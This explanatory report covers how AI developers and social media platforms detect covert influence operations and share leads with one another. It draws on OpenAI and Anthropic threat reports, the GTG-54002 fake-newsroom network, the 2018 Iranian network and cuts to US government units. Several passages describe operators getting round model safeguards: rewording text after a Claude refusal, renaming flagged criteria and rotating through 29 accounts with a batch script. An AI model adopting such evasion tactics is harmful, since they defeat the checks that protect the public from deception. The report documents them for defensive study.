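# How competing AI developers share intelligence on covert influence operations

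## Influence operations and what an AI developer can see of them

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators may work for a government, a political party or a marketing firm hired to run it. These operations used to require many people, including writers, translators, web designers and someone to keep hundreds of fake accounts looking active. Operators now use commercial AI models for part of this work. The companies that develop those models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), look for this kind of use and ban the accounts they catch. OpenAI began publishing its findings in February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a total of more than 40 networks by October 2025, including some involved in scams and hacking.

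These developers compete for the same customers. An operator who loses an account with one developer can open another with a rival, which may not know who the operator is unless somebody tells it. A developer can share only what it can find out, and that is less than one might expect given that it holds the operator's prompts.

Definitions of influence operations center on concealment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes them as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines them more broadly, as efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically" while concealing origin, sponsorship or coordination.

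That "typically" matters in cases that resemble open propaganda. A state broadcaster that praises its government under its own name is not acting covertly. Anthropic nevertheless classified four accounts as an influence operation when their users wrote copy for Russian state outlets such as Sputnik and RT. The users had tried to hide their identities, and they passed Russian claims through chains of outlets until the claims looked independently confirmed.

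Influence operations are harder to distinguish from ordinary political speech when operators borrow opinions that real people hold, as they often do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote English comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts on X posted the comments with links to genuine news stories. Many Americans hold this view, and OpenAI called the debate legitimate. It counted the comments as part of an operation because the writers posed as Americans while probably working for a Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. OpenAI depends on data centres and was judging speech that ran against its own interests, so readers may want to treat its judgement with some caution.

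A cyberattack targets computers, while an influence operation targets what people believe, though some people do both. One person broke into at least 14 organisations and then put stolen records on the dark web, where visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic classified the case as a cyber operation. The difference matters for sharing because a company that finds a comment about electricity prices can't assume it is malicious, as it could with malware.

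### What each company sees

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) places AI developers between the upstream firms that supply operators with email and internet service and the downstream websites and social media platforms where the content appears. The developer sees the operator's plans, drafts, hours of activity, the language of the prompts, and sometimes progress reports to a boss.

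With this view, a developer can connect activity that looks unrelated from outside. One set of ChatGPT accounts in the same report wrote short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. OpenAI wrote that, from the comments alone, it might have attributed the activity to "Spamouflage", a long-running Chinese operation. But the accounts also wrote long anti-American articles in Spanish, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published. A platform that saw only the comments would have had no reason to connect them with the articles.

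Once the operation goes live, the developer can no longer see it. Anthropic acknowledges this, and from that point relies on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports. The platform can see more at this stage, including when someone created an account, where its administrators log in, who follows it and how far a post spreads, but it cannot see the prompt used to generate the post.

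OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, which OpenAI named "No Bell", that left some evidence on Facebook and some that only OpenAI could see. Facebook showed that pages posing as African news outlets had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. Only OpenAI could see that the ChatGPT user who wrote for those pages pasted in Russian-language edits from a manager. The investigation started because Meta, which owns Facebook, had sent OpenAI a private tip about suspected activity.

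Even the two halves together may leave out most of an operation. In the Russian campaign of August 2026, ChatGPT produced little more than social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. The operators had built the institute's website without ChatGPT. OpenAI followed the posts to the site, checked a sample of 36 articles, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Other developers may also hold parts of an operation. An operator in Bangladesh had Claude write at least 1,500 prompts for images, which Claude cannot generate, so Anthropic supposes that the prompts went to other companies' models. At least one of those companies probably has the images but may not know what they were for.

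People outside the companies are worse placed than any of the companies to identify an influence campaign. In *IO Factory*, a paper on simulating such campaigns, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can identify a campaign from isolated messages. Each message may look ordinary, and the evidence is in how accounts coordinate over time. Researchers and journalists often cannot get the data that would show this coordination, because platforms restrict access and each platform holds only part of the data.

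### From signal to ban

Anthropic trains automated systems to detect the patterns people leave when they plan a campaign, pick targets and write the material. An investigation can begin with a signal from these systems or a tip from outside the company. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the company found seven through its own detection and investigations and two through tips. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other, about activity in Kenya, came from OpenAI.

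Requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website are hard to classify automatically, and OpenAI calls them the "gray zone". A student and a propagandist may ask for the same translation of a speech, and that request alone doesn't distinguish them. But the propagandist might also ask for forty more translations with the same slant, or for every trace of Russian phrasing to be removed. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges, partly to avoid disrupting everyday users.

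A refusal stops one piece of text, but the operator also learns from it which words to avoid, and the next request may look more innocent. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write for a local radio station and at one point asked for text that named real people as militants, in order to draw security forces against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead. When Claude flagged the political criteria in a scoring sheet for the station's staff, the operator gave them neutral names and went on scoring.

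Human investigators look for accounts and sessions that belong to the same operator. The Bangladeshi operator, who made up news stories in favour of the Awami League party, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A program called "fake_news_3.py" sent the requests, always for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. One such batch proves little, but when the same batch comes from many accounts, it is a behavioural signature, a recurring pattern of use that can identify an operator even under a new name.

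Investigators also search the open web for text that the model wrote. In an operation linked to the Russian "Rybar" network, one ChatGPT user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI took this as a sign that the size of the account mattered more than the AI-written text. Such a match is the strongest evidence in most of these cases, since it ties a prompt to a public post. Without one, the developer knows little beyond what the operator wanted to publish.

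The next step is attribution, a judgement of who is behind the operation, stated with a degree of confidence. Careless operators make this easier. Three Iranian operators hid behind foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. Anthropic had "high confidence" that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. In the second of the two Chinese cases of June 2026, OpenAI concluded only that the users probably supported the aims of the Chinese Communist Party, and said it could not establish which institution they belonged to. Outsiders can check the public posts, but not the prompts or account data, which stay with the company. They therefore largely have to trust the company's attribution unless somebody else arrives at the same names, as All Eyes on Wagner did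 in the Central African case.

Banning the operator's accounts is the simplest step and the most limited, because it cuts off access to the model but leaves every fake profile in place. After OpenAI banned a small, probably Chinese network that had smeared the president of the Philippines, the news site Philstar found that some of the network's X accounts were still active. Once it has banned an operator, Anthropic adds detection rules based on that operator's behavioural signature. It said it expected the Bangladeshi operator to try again.

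### A worked example: GTG-54002

GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for an actor it has observed abusing AI. GTG-54002 was a business that ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms, each with its own X account. Their articles carried the names of reporters who did not exist. The business also ran more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles, and many of these accounts had AI-generated profile photos.

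The operator used one Claude account to generate the text, at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were original. For others, the operator took a story by a real journalist and had Claude rewrite it to suit a particular country and political angle. The same story might be slanted left for one audience and right for another, given a political point it never had, or published on another continent without its context. The operator asked for the same format in every prompt, with a fixed data structure, web-ready text, exact character limits, and three or four links to other articles on the site. This format let the operator publish automatically, and the links were meant to raise the sites in search rankings. Individually, the prompts are good examples of the grey zone, because an honest content-marketing firm could send the same ones.

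Timing and shared infrastructure exposed the network. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region. The operator had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and had created most of the fake X accounts in June and July. All the sites ran behind a single deployment (one installation of software with a hosting service), and its identifier linked about 70 supposedly separate newsrooms to one account. Anthropic traced the account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

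Anthropic could not identify who was paying. The sites changed political sides from country to country, which is consistent with a firm working for hire. Anthropic saw signs of a customer with a stake in the Congo conflict but found no evidence that a government directed the network. It describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, but the 318 articles about the country are under four per cent of the total, so they are weaker evidence of such a customer than the phrase suggests. The network's followers are better evidence, because in the first weeks most of the fake personas that followed its X accounts had ties to Congo, and the Congolese news page was the most popular.

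Anthropic banned the account and the agency, built new detection rules, and published the deployment identifier with a sample of the sites so that other companies could act. It also wrote that it had disrupted the operation early. Most articles had drawn little visible engagement, which supports that claim, but the timing is less clearly early. The report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had been publishing for at least two and a half months after the three-minute burst. Throughout that time, anyone who compared the sites could have seen the burst on the open web. The hosting company had one customer with 70 newspapers, and X had more than 300 of the network's accounts, most of them created within two months.

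### How far an operation reached

Developers grade their cases on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 so researchers could compare operations as they find them. *The Breakout Scale* bases grades on things outsiders can observe and verify, because investigators rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve. The grade depends mainly on how many platforms and how many separate communities the content reached.

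| Category | What puts an operation there | A case with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays within one community on one platform | The comments on US data centres (OpenAI) |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one | GTG-54002 (Anthropic) |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end (OpenAI) |
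| Four | It leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it | "No Bell", at the lower end (OpenAI) |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | |

Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases. It put one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three, and one, the radio station in Bangui, in Four. The ratings may be low because the bans came in time, because these operations were ineffective, or because more effective ones went undetected. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, so they can't be used to estimate what is typical.

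The companies apply the scale slightly differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. OpenAI usually describes Category Two as activity on several platforms without significant breakout, which fits the Bangladeshi operation rather well. Outside research can also change a rating. OpenAI moved a Russian operation called "Stop News" from Category Three to Category Two after VIGINUM, a French government agency, and independent researchers showed that its partnerships with British websites were probably fictitious. Nimmo is the first-named author of the report that corrected the rating.

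The Breakout Scale also does not measure changes in belief, however carefully people use it. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), which compares six methods of judging impact, lists no indicator of such changes for the scale. It distinguishes potential impact, which analysts infer from reach and engagement, from effective impact, which is what people went on to think or do. Establishing effective impact usually takes research with human subjects, which a company that bans accounts week by week is in no position to run.

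The scale was also built for operations meant to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes a framework that would count one-to-one contact between people and AI, and gradual efforts to join a community. In one case from Anthropic's own report, operators linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude imitate a real activist and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not know they were being deceived. The operators compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran from about 52,000 messages. The operation is in Category Two, but that rating does not reflect the harm to the individuals it deceived.

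### How a finding reaches a competitor

Another gap, according to EU DisinfoLab, is that most of these frameworks rate the operation but not the response to it. A low rating therefore doesn't show whether a tip from one company to another made any difference.

A developer can share such a finding in four ways. It can tip off a rival privately, go through an industry forum whose members exchange information under agreed terms, publish a report that everyone can read, including the people running the operation, or inform a government, which may warn others. Sharing with governments is the hardest for outsiders to trace, because Anthropic says only that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", without naming them.

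The information shared through these routes also varies. Indicators are specific traces that another company can search for, such as a domain, an account name or an IP address. They are exact and quick to use, but an operator can replace a domain in an afternoon, and a list of X accounts is more useful to X than to a rival developer. An email address may be more useful. In one hacking case, OpenAI found that the address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Behavioural signatures still work after an operator changes accounts, as long as the operator keeps the same habits. Attribution gives the recipient somebody to look for, but a wrong attribution does more damage than a wrong indicator or signature.

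Three tests help to judge whether sharing worked:

- Did the recipient learn something new?
- Did it act on what it learned?
- Did this hinder the operation, or only displace it to another model or tool?

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024, in a case it called "A2Z". Anthropic's public report had enabled OpenAI to make the connection, so the case clearly passes the first test. OpenAI did not report any new bans as a result, so it is unclear whether the case passes the second. On the third test, the same actor's appearance at two developers looks like displacement, although the operator may have been using both companies' models all along.

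A developer that shares tips with its competitors can hope to receive tips in return. A competitor may also have the context needed to recognize a harmless-looking translation as evidence of an influence operation. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that "no one entity has a monopoly on detection", and said that it had benefited from other companies' tips as much as they had from its own.

The companies write less in their reports about the reasons not to share intelligence. A tip takes investigators' time, reveals something about how the sender detects abuse, and may lead a rival to ban an innocent customer. The law also restricts what a company may disclose about its users. Publication carries a further risk because operators adapt to what they read. For example, several began removing long dashes from their texts once people online started treating them as a sign of AI writing. Finally, a developer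 that has banned an operator has already dealt with its own problem, and if the operator moves to a competitor, the competitor has to deal with the abuse and the embarrassment.

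## How social media companies shared leads from 2017 to 2025

Social media companies had to decide whether to share leads several years before AI developers did. During the 2016 US presidential election, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on several platforms at once. Twitter (now X) worked out the extent of the problem on its own platform only a year later. Its chief executive told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Twitter had found 50,258 automated accounts with Russian links that posted about the election (Dorsey, 2018, *Testimony of Jack Dorsey*). These accounts posted roughly one per cent of election tweets in the ten weeks Twitter studied. "We each possess information the other does not have," Dorsey said of Twitter, its competitors and the government.

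Companies and police had long exchanged information about child abuse and terrorism, where platforms can match files against shared databases of digital fingerprints. Sharing information about foreign propaganda was newer. The FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force in November 2017, and in May 2018 Facebook invited competitors and officials to its headquarters. Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, proposed discussing "practical ways" of working with law enforcement, according to the invitation quoted by Rappler.

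Eight companies attended the meeting, including Google, Microsoft and Twitter. Attendees described it as tense in a New York Times story carried by WRAL TechWire (2018). The companies explained what they were seeing on their platforms and repeatedly asked what to expect next, but the officials gave them no specific intelligence. One attendee said the companies left believing they would be on their own.

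### The Iranian network of August 2018

That summer's big lead came from FireEye, a private security firm. Lee Foster, who managed the firm's team of analysts, explained in The New York Times' *How FireEye Helped Facebook Spot a Disinformation Campaign* (2018) that they had noticed a few accounts whose political posts didn't fit their claimed identities. Many of the accounts shared articles from Liberty Front Press, a supposedly independent news site that had copied most of its content from outlets such as Politico and CNN. The analysts spent two months mapping the accounts linked to the site, taking care not to alert the operators.

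Registration records connected the site to others. According to FireEye's *Suspected Iranian Influence Operation* (2018), somebody registered the domain on 1 May 2017 with an email address that also appeared in advertisements for web designers in Tehran. Nineteen days later, the listed owner became "Alton Ryan" of San Jose, California. The same email address had also been used to register an older news site, whose later records linked it, through a Persian religious site, to a fake Latin American outlet. FireEye found at least 11 Twitter accounts that had been presented as part of Liberty Front Press. Most had Iranian phone numbers, though they claimed to be in the United States.

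FireEye attributed the operation to Iranian actors with only "moderate confidence", because such operations imitate real political activity and this one might have included some that was genuine. It published the account names and registration details, so outsiders could check much of its reasoning. Investigators at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, did so within days. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) judged that no single clue was conclusive but that they reinforced one another.

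The three big platforms learned of the network at different times. Google's *An update on state-sponsored activity*, first published on 23 August, says Google had worked with FireEye on the case over the previous two months. Facebook received its tip in July. Google may have learned of it earlier because it hired FireEye to supply intelligence, though Foster would not say whether the research was for a client.

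Twitter seems to have heard last, and accounts differ on how it found out. DW's *Facebook, Twitter remove suspicious accounts* reported that FireEye had tipped off both Facebook and Twitter. The New York Times reported that Twitter got no advance notice from FireEye, and that several fake profiles were still live on the evening of 21 August, hours after Facebook announced its removals. Dorsey's testimony fits the Times report better. He said an "industry peer", which he didn't name, had told Twitter in August about suspicious activity on the peer's own platform. Facebook is the most likely candidate, since it and Twitter announced their removals on the same day.

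| Company | Source of the lead | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | FireEye, from about late June | 39 YouTube channels, 6 blogs and 13 Google+ accounts, announced on 23 August |
| Facebook | FireEye, in July | 652 pages, groups and accounts, announced on 21 August |
| Twitter | A competitor, in August | 284 accounts by 21 August, and 486 more within a week |

The recipients found more than the tips named. FireEye pointed Google to nine accounts, and Google's own list had 58 channels, blogs and accounts. Twitter searched its records for phone numbers and email addresses, and six days after its first suspensions it announced that it had suspended 486 more accounts (Morris, 2018, *Twitter Suspends Nearly 500 More Accounts for ‘Coordinated Manipulation’*). Only the companies that ran the services could have made those searches.

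FireEye's tip probably did not lead to all 652 of Facebook's removals, though The New York Times credited it with all of them. Facebook's *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2018) divides the network into three clusters. The tip led to 223 pages, groups and accounts around Liberty Front Press, and from there to 87 more whose operators also tried to hack accounts and spread malware. Facebook had discovered the remaining cluster of 339 in August 2017, almost a year before FireEye got in touch. That cluster's pages had by far the largest audience, about 813,000 followers. The three clusters add up to 649, three short of the announced total.

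Facebook's director of security, Chad Greene, explained in the same post why the company sometimes waits to remove a network. Removing it early limits the harm but warns the operators while investigators still know little about them. Greene wrote that Facebook often shares intelligence with other companies once it has "a basic grasp" of what is happening. That helps the other companies protect their users and gives Facebook information about how the operators behave elsewhere.

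In this case, Google's additional information improved the attribution. FireEye had registration records and phone codes, while Google could compare the operators' account data and internet addresses with those of Iran's state broadcaster, Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting. Google concluded that the broadcaster had run the effort since at least January 2017. It withheld the technical details to avoid helping other operators, so outsiders could not verify this evidence. A senior Iranian diplomat called the companies' claims "ridiculous", according to Crisis Group.

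Sharing passes the first two tests, because Twitter learned something from a competitor and acted on it. The operation lost hundreds of accounts but did not stop, and its two main websites were still up the day after the removals. Even before August, an account called LFPressBahrin had appeared after Twitter suspended one called LFPressBahrain. A week after the removals, Stubbs and Bing reported on a further set of Iranian sites in *Iran-based political influence operation*. FireEye had matched one of the largest to an email address from the exposed network. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* recorded that Facebook removed another 82 Iranian pages, accounts and groups in October, though these may have belonged to someone else.

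### Regular meetings and outside investigators

Three days after Facebook's announcement, a dozen companies were due to meet at Twitter's headquarters. Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, had invited them the week before. According to BuzzFeed News, each company would present its work against influence operations, and the group would discuss whether to meet regularly. The Washington Examiner's *Tech companies hold briefing on election security* (2018) reported that, on the same day, Facebook and Microsoft held a separate briefing with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and associations of state election officials.

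Platforms and agencies met again in September 2019 to prepare for the 2020 presidential election. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Meets With FBI to Discuss 2020 Election Security* quotes a US intelligence official as saying that the purpose was to set "shared goals". By 2020 such meetings were routine. The agencies could share what they learned from spying and criminal investigations, and the platforms could search for the accounts involved. Dorsey had told the Senate that the companies needed some information that only the agencies had.

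Outside investigators also helped, because they could follow an operation from one platform to the next. Two of the best known were Graphika, a company that maps how online accounts connect, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that Stamos founded after leaving Facebook. Platforms gave them data on the networks being removed, and the investigators published their own analyses. In August 2022 the two groups jointly examined accounts that Twitter and Meta had taken down for promoting pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. They traced the same campaign to five other social media services. The platforms named the United States as a likely country of origin.

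### The censorship objection and *Murthy v. Missouri*

Officials also contacted platforms about what Americans were posting. In 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, forwarded platforms reports from state and local election officials about false claims about voting, including some by Americans. In 2021 White House officials pressed Facebook over posts about COVID-19. One of them, Andy Slavitt, told the company that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court sides with Biden administration in social media censorship case*.

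Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that officials had violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms to suppress lawful speech. The government replied that it had only made requests. On 4 July 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana said the evidence showed "an almost dystopian scenario" and barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove protected speech.

The judge's order explicitly allowed officials to warn platforms about foreign attempts to influence elections, but they largely stopped doing so. That November, Meta said that in July the US government had paused its sharing of threats related to foreign election interference. Legal exposure can evidently deter officials from sharing tips that the law permits, because an official who is unsure what is allowed has little to gain by taking the risk.

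An appeals court narrowed the injunction, and the Supreme Court suspended it in October 2023 while it considered the case. On 26 June 2024 the Court threw it out by six votes to three, deciding only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To have standing, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury and trace it to the people they are suing (Mayer Brown, 2024). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found no "concrete link" between the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts and officials' conduct, according to Howe in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had often used their own judgement.

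The Court did not decide when an official's request becomes unconstitutional coercion. Fritze and Fung reported for CNN that, in practice, the Department of Homeland Security could keep flagging posts it suspected came from foreign agents. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have decided the free-speech question in favor of at least one plaintiff.

Defenders of the old arrangement see it as protection against foreign deception. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press argued that officials should be "allowed, even encouraged" to give platforms factual information about foreign interference. Critics such as Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky (2024) argued in *Americans’ Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court* that the Supreme Court case was about the government's "coordinated censorship" of dissent on COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

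The critics' best evidence concerns real Americans who said what they thought, while the defenders' best evidence concerns fake accounts run from abroad. But the two kinds of account can post similar things. One of the Iranian accounts posed as a supporter of Senator Bernie Sanders and used hashtags such as #Resist and #VoteBlue2018, as many real Americans did. Platforms can remove such an account because of its phone number and its links to other fake accounts, without judging its opinions. Avoiding such judgments is harder when an official sends them a list of objectionable posts.

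The critics also have a point about accurate tips, since a platform may find it hard to ignore a request from a government that can investigate or regulate it, even if nobody makes a threat. A competitor's tip doesn't carry that pressure, although the competitor may have commercial motives.

The parties settled the lawsuit in March 2026. According to *Government Censorship Case Ends With New Limits on Agency Pressure*, an account by the advocacy group Standing for Freedom Center, the settlement binds the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA for ten years. They may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove protected speech. By that account, CISA could still pass on a lead about a foreign operation if it made no such threat.

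### Fewer people to send or receive a tip

The House Judiciary Committee, under the Republican Jim Jordan, also put pressure on companies and researchers by demanding records from them. It concluded in a 2024 report that the Biden White House had coerced platforms. Stacey Plaskett, a Democratic delegate, called the effort a last-ditch attempt to influence the Supreme Court. Stanford let most of its Internet Observatory's staff go that year, after several subpoenas and lawsuits.

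The platforms had already been cutting staff. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees within days, and Meta announced some 21,000 job cuts over the following months. Those totals don't show how many investigators left, but a shared lead is only useful if someone at the receiving company has time to read it.

The US government then closed or reduced four of its own units:

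- **FBI:** The second Trump administration closed the Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. The task force had investigated foreign deception and shared information with state officials and social media companies, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.
- **State Department:** The department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its successor office in April 2025 and accused it of censoring Americans.
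- **CISA:** The agency halted its work on election disinformation in early 2025 and put staff who had done it on leave.
- **Office of the Director of National Intelligence:** The office scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and gave many of its duties to other offices. The center had earlier exposed an Iranian effort against Donald Trump.

### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first national elections after these closures. CISA had run a war room in every federal election since 2018 to exchange intelligence with state and local officials. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be "largely absent from the action" this time. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and concluded that federal channels for warning election officials were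 at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

Companies noticed the change too. Sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) said cooperation was weakening between the federal government and its partners in the states and in industry. Some critics of the cuts helped build what was cut, including Jessica Brandt, who directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center during the 2024 election and discussed the threat in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). These accounts are good evidence that less information was being shared, but they don't establish that a foreign operation succeeded as a result.

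The government still paid some attention to the subject. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence, according to *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In October, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, told reporters that their access had improved under the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton. They also described Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese efforts, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). However, better briefings for lawmakers don't give leads to companies' investigators.

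Democratic lawmakers also accused social media companies and AI developers of "backsliding" and asked them for stronger safeguards against foreign influence campaigns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). So by December 2026, companies that wanted to share leads had to depend much more on each other than they had in 2020.

### What AI developers inherited

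Some of the people who did this work later moved to AI developers. Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, worked at the Atlantic Council's research lab, Graphika and Meta before joining OpenAI. AI developers also use some of the same methods. Anthropic connected GTG-54002's websites through one deployment identifier, much as FireEye had done with a Tehran email address. Developers also state their confidence in an attribution, as FireEye did.

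Part of the vocabulary for influence operations comes from Facebook, which banned the Iranian network for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks of accounts that mislead people about who is behind them and what they are doing. The term describes conduct rather than opinions, and OpenAI relied on the same distinction with the data-centre comments.

AI developers get less help from outsiders than the platforms did. FireEye could discover Liberty Front Press by reading public posts, but a public post may contain no sign of the model that wrote it. Outsiders also find it harder to check AI developers' findings. In October 2018 Twitter released an archive of tweets from the Iranian accounts it had suspended, so researchers could study the network themselves. AI developers usually publish only summaries and short extracts, because prompts may contain the personal details of people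 who had no part in the operation. A developer that suspects a customer of working for a foreign government can also no longer consult an FBI task force.

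## Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024: the first shared cases

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five government-linked hacking groups. It had found them with help from Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 hostile groups, 160 of them state actors. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how Microsoft collected activity from servers and other infrastructure that it knew belonged to the groups and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its models. Without that lead, a question that Russian military intelligence asked about satellites might have looked harmless.

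OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists fairly ordinary tasks, such as looking things up, translating and finding errors in code. Forest Blizzard, the Russian group, asked about satellite communication and radar imaging. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, searched for defence experts and drafted text for phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing a password. Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, wrote one such email in the name of an international development agency and another to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, while Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and looked up intelligence agencies.

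This was mostly a cyber case because none of these groups used the models to publish anything that might sway opinion. The phishing emails most resembled an influence operation because they also hid who was writing, but their purpose was to get into someone's computer or account. Hacking groups are also easier for two companies to discuss than influence operations. Other security researchers already tracked Forest Blizzard under names such as APT28 and Fancy Bear, and the companies did not have to distinguish technical questions, such as those about radar, from legitimate political speech.

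Outsiders could check very little of this. Neither company published the prompts, the number of accounts or the traces that led OpenAI to the accounts. Both reported that the models had given the hackers little new help, a conclusion in which they had a commercial interest.

On the same day, Microsoft promised to notify other AI providers promptly when it saw a hostile group using their services, and to share relevant data so they could verify the finding and act under their own policies. The promise also covered "advanced persistent manipulators", a term for groups that run long-term influence operations.

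### OpenAI's first report on influence operations

OpenAI turned to reporting on influence operations three and a half months later. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), published in full on 30 May, covers five operations that the company had disrupted in the previous three months. Nimmo is its only named author.

| Operation | Who was behind it | What they used the models for | Breakout Scale category |
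|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Individuals from Russia | Code for posting automatically on Telegram, and political comments in Russian and English | One |
| Doppelganger | People acting for a persistent Russian operation | Comments in five languages, translated articles and headlines | Two |
| Spamouflage | A persistent Chinese operation | Comments and articles, debugging, and summaries of posts by critics of the Chinese government | Two |
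| International Union of Virtual Media | An Iranian organisation | Articles, headlines and website tags | Two |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns | Articles, comments and fake personas | Two |

The operators could write more text with fewer language mistakes, but OpenAI found no sign that this had won them a larger audience. One Doppelganger post on the meme-sharing site 9GAG received 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. The Iranian organisation's accounts on three social networks had 360 followers in total. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its product did little harm, though outsiders could look at many of these posts and sites themselves. The engagement figures for STOIC may be too low, because Meta and X had already disabled many of its accounts.

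Researchers had already described four of the five operations. OpenAI cited Microsoft's research on Doppelganger and Spamouflage, along with work by Meta, Graphika, EU DisinfoLab, the FBI and others. For the Iranian operation, it cited August 2018 investigations by FireEye (since renamed Mandiant) and Reuters. OpenAI had no public chatbot then, so nobody would have thought to tip it off. Published findings can still help a company in that position later.

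OpenAI also wrote in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its investigations had benefited from sharing within the industry, but it did not describe any private tip. It sent "detailed threat indicators" to other companies and published domain names for independent researchers. One domain belonged to a previously unreported Spamouflage site that attacked Chinese dissidents as traitors. OpenAI did not name the companies or report what they did with the indicators, so outsiders can't tell whether this sharing led to any action.

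The STOIC case shows why a developer's ban can add to a platform's. In March 2024 the Atlantic Council's DFRLab described some of the firm's fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X. The platforms disabled them, but the firm acquired new ones. OpenAI could cut off the firm's access to the tool that wrote the comments, and in May it disrupted some of the firm's activity on the Indian elections less than 24 hours after that activity began.

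### STORM-2035

In August 2024, a Microsoft report helped OpenAI find an influence operation among its users. On 9 August, Microsoft published *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, its third report on foreign threats to that year's presidential election. One page described Storm-2035, an Iranian network of four websites that posed as news outlets and addressed American voters on both the left and the right. The network was part of a larger campaign, active since at least 2020, with more than a dozen such sites in several languages.

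Microsoft named three of the four sites:

- **EvenPolitics** published about ten articles a week. Mandiant had written about it in 2022, and X had removed a network of fake accounts that promoted it.
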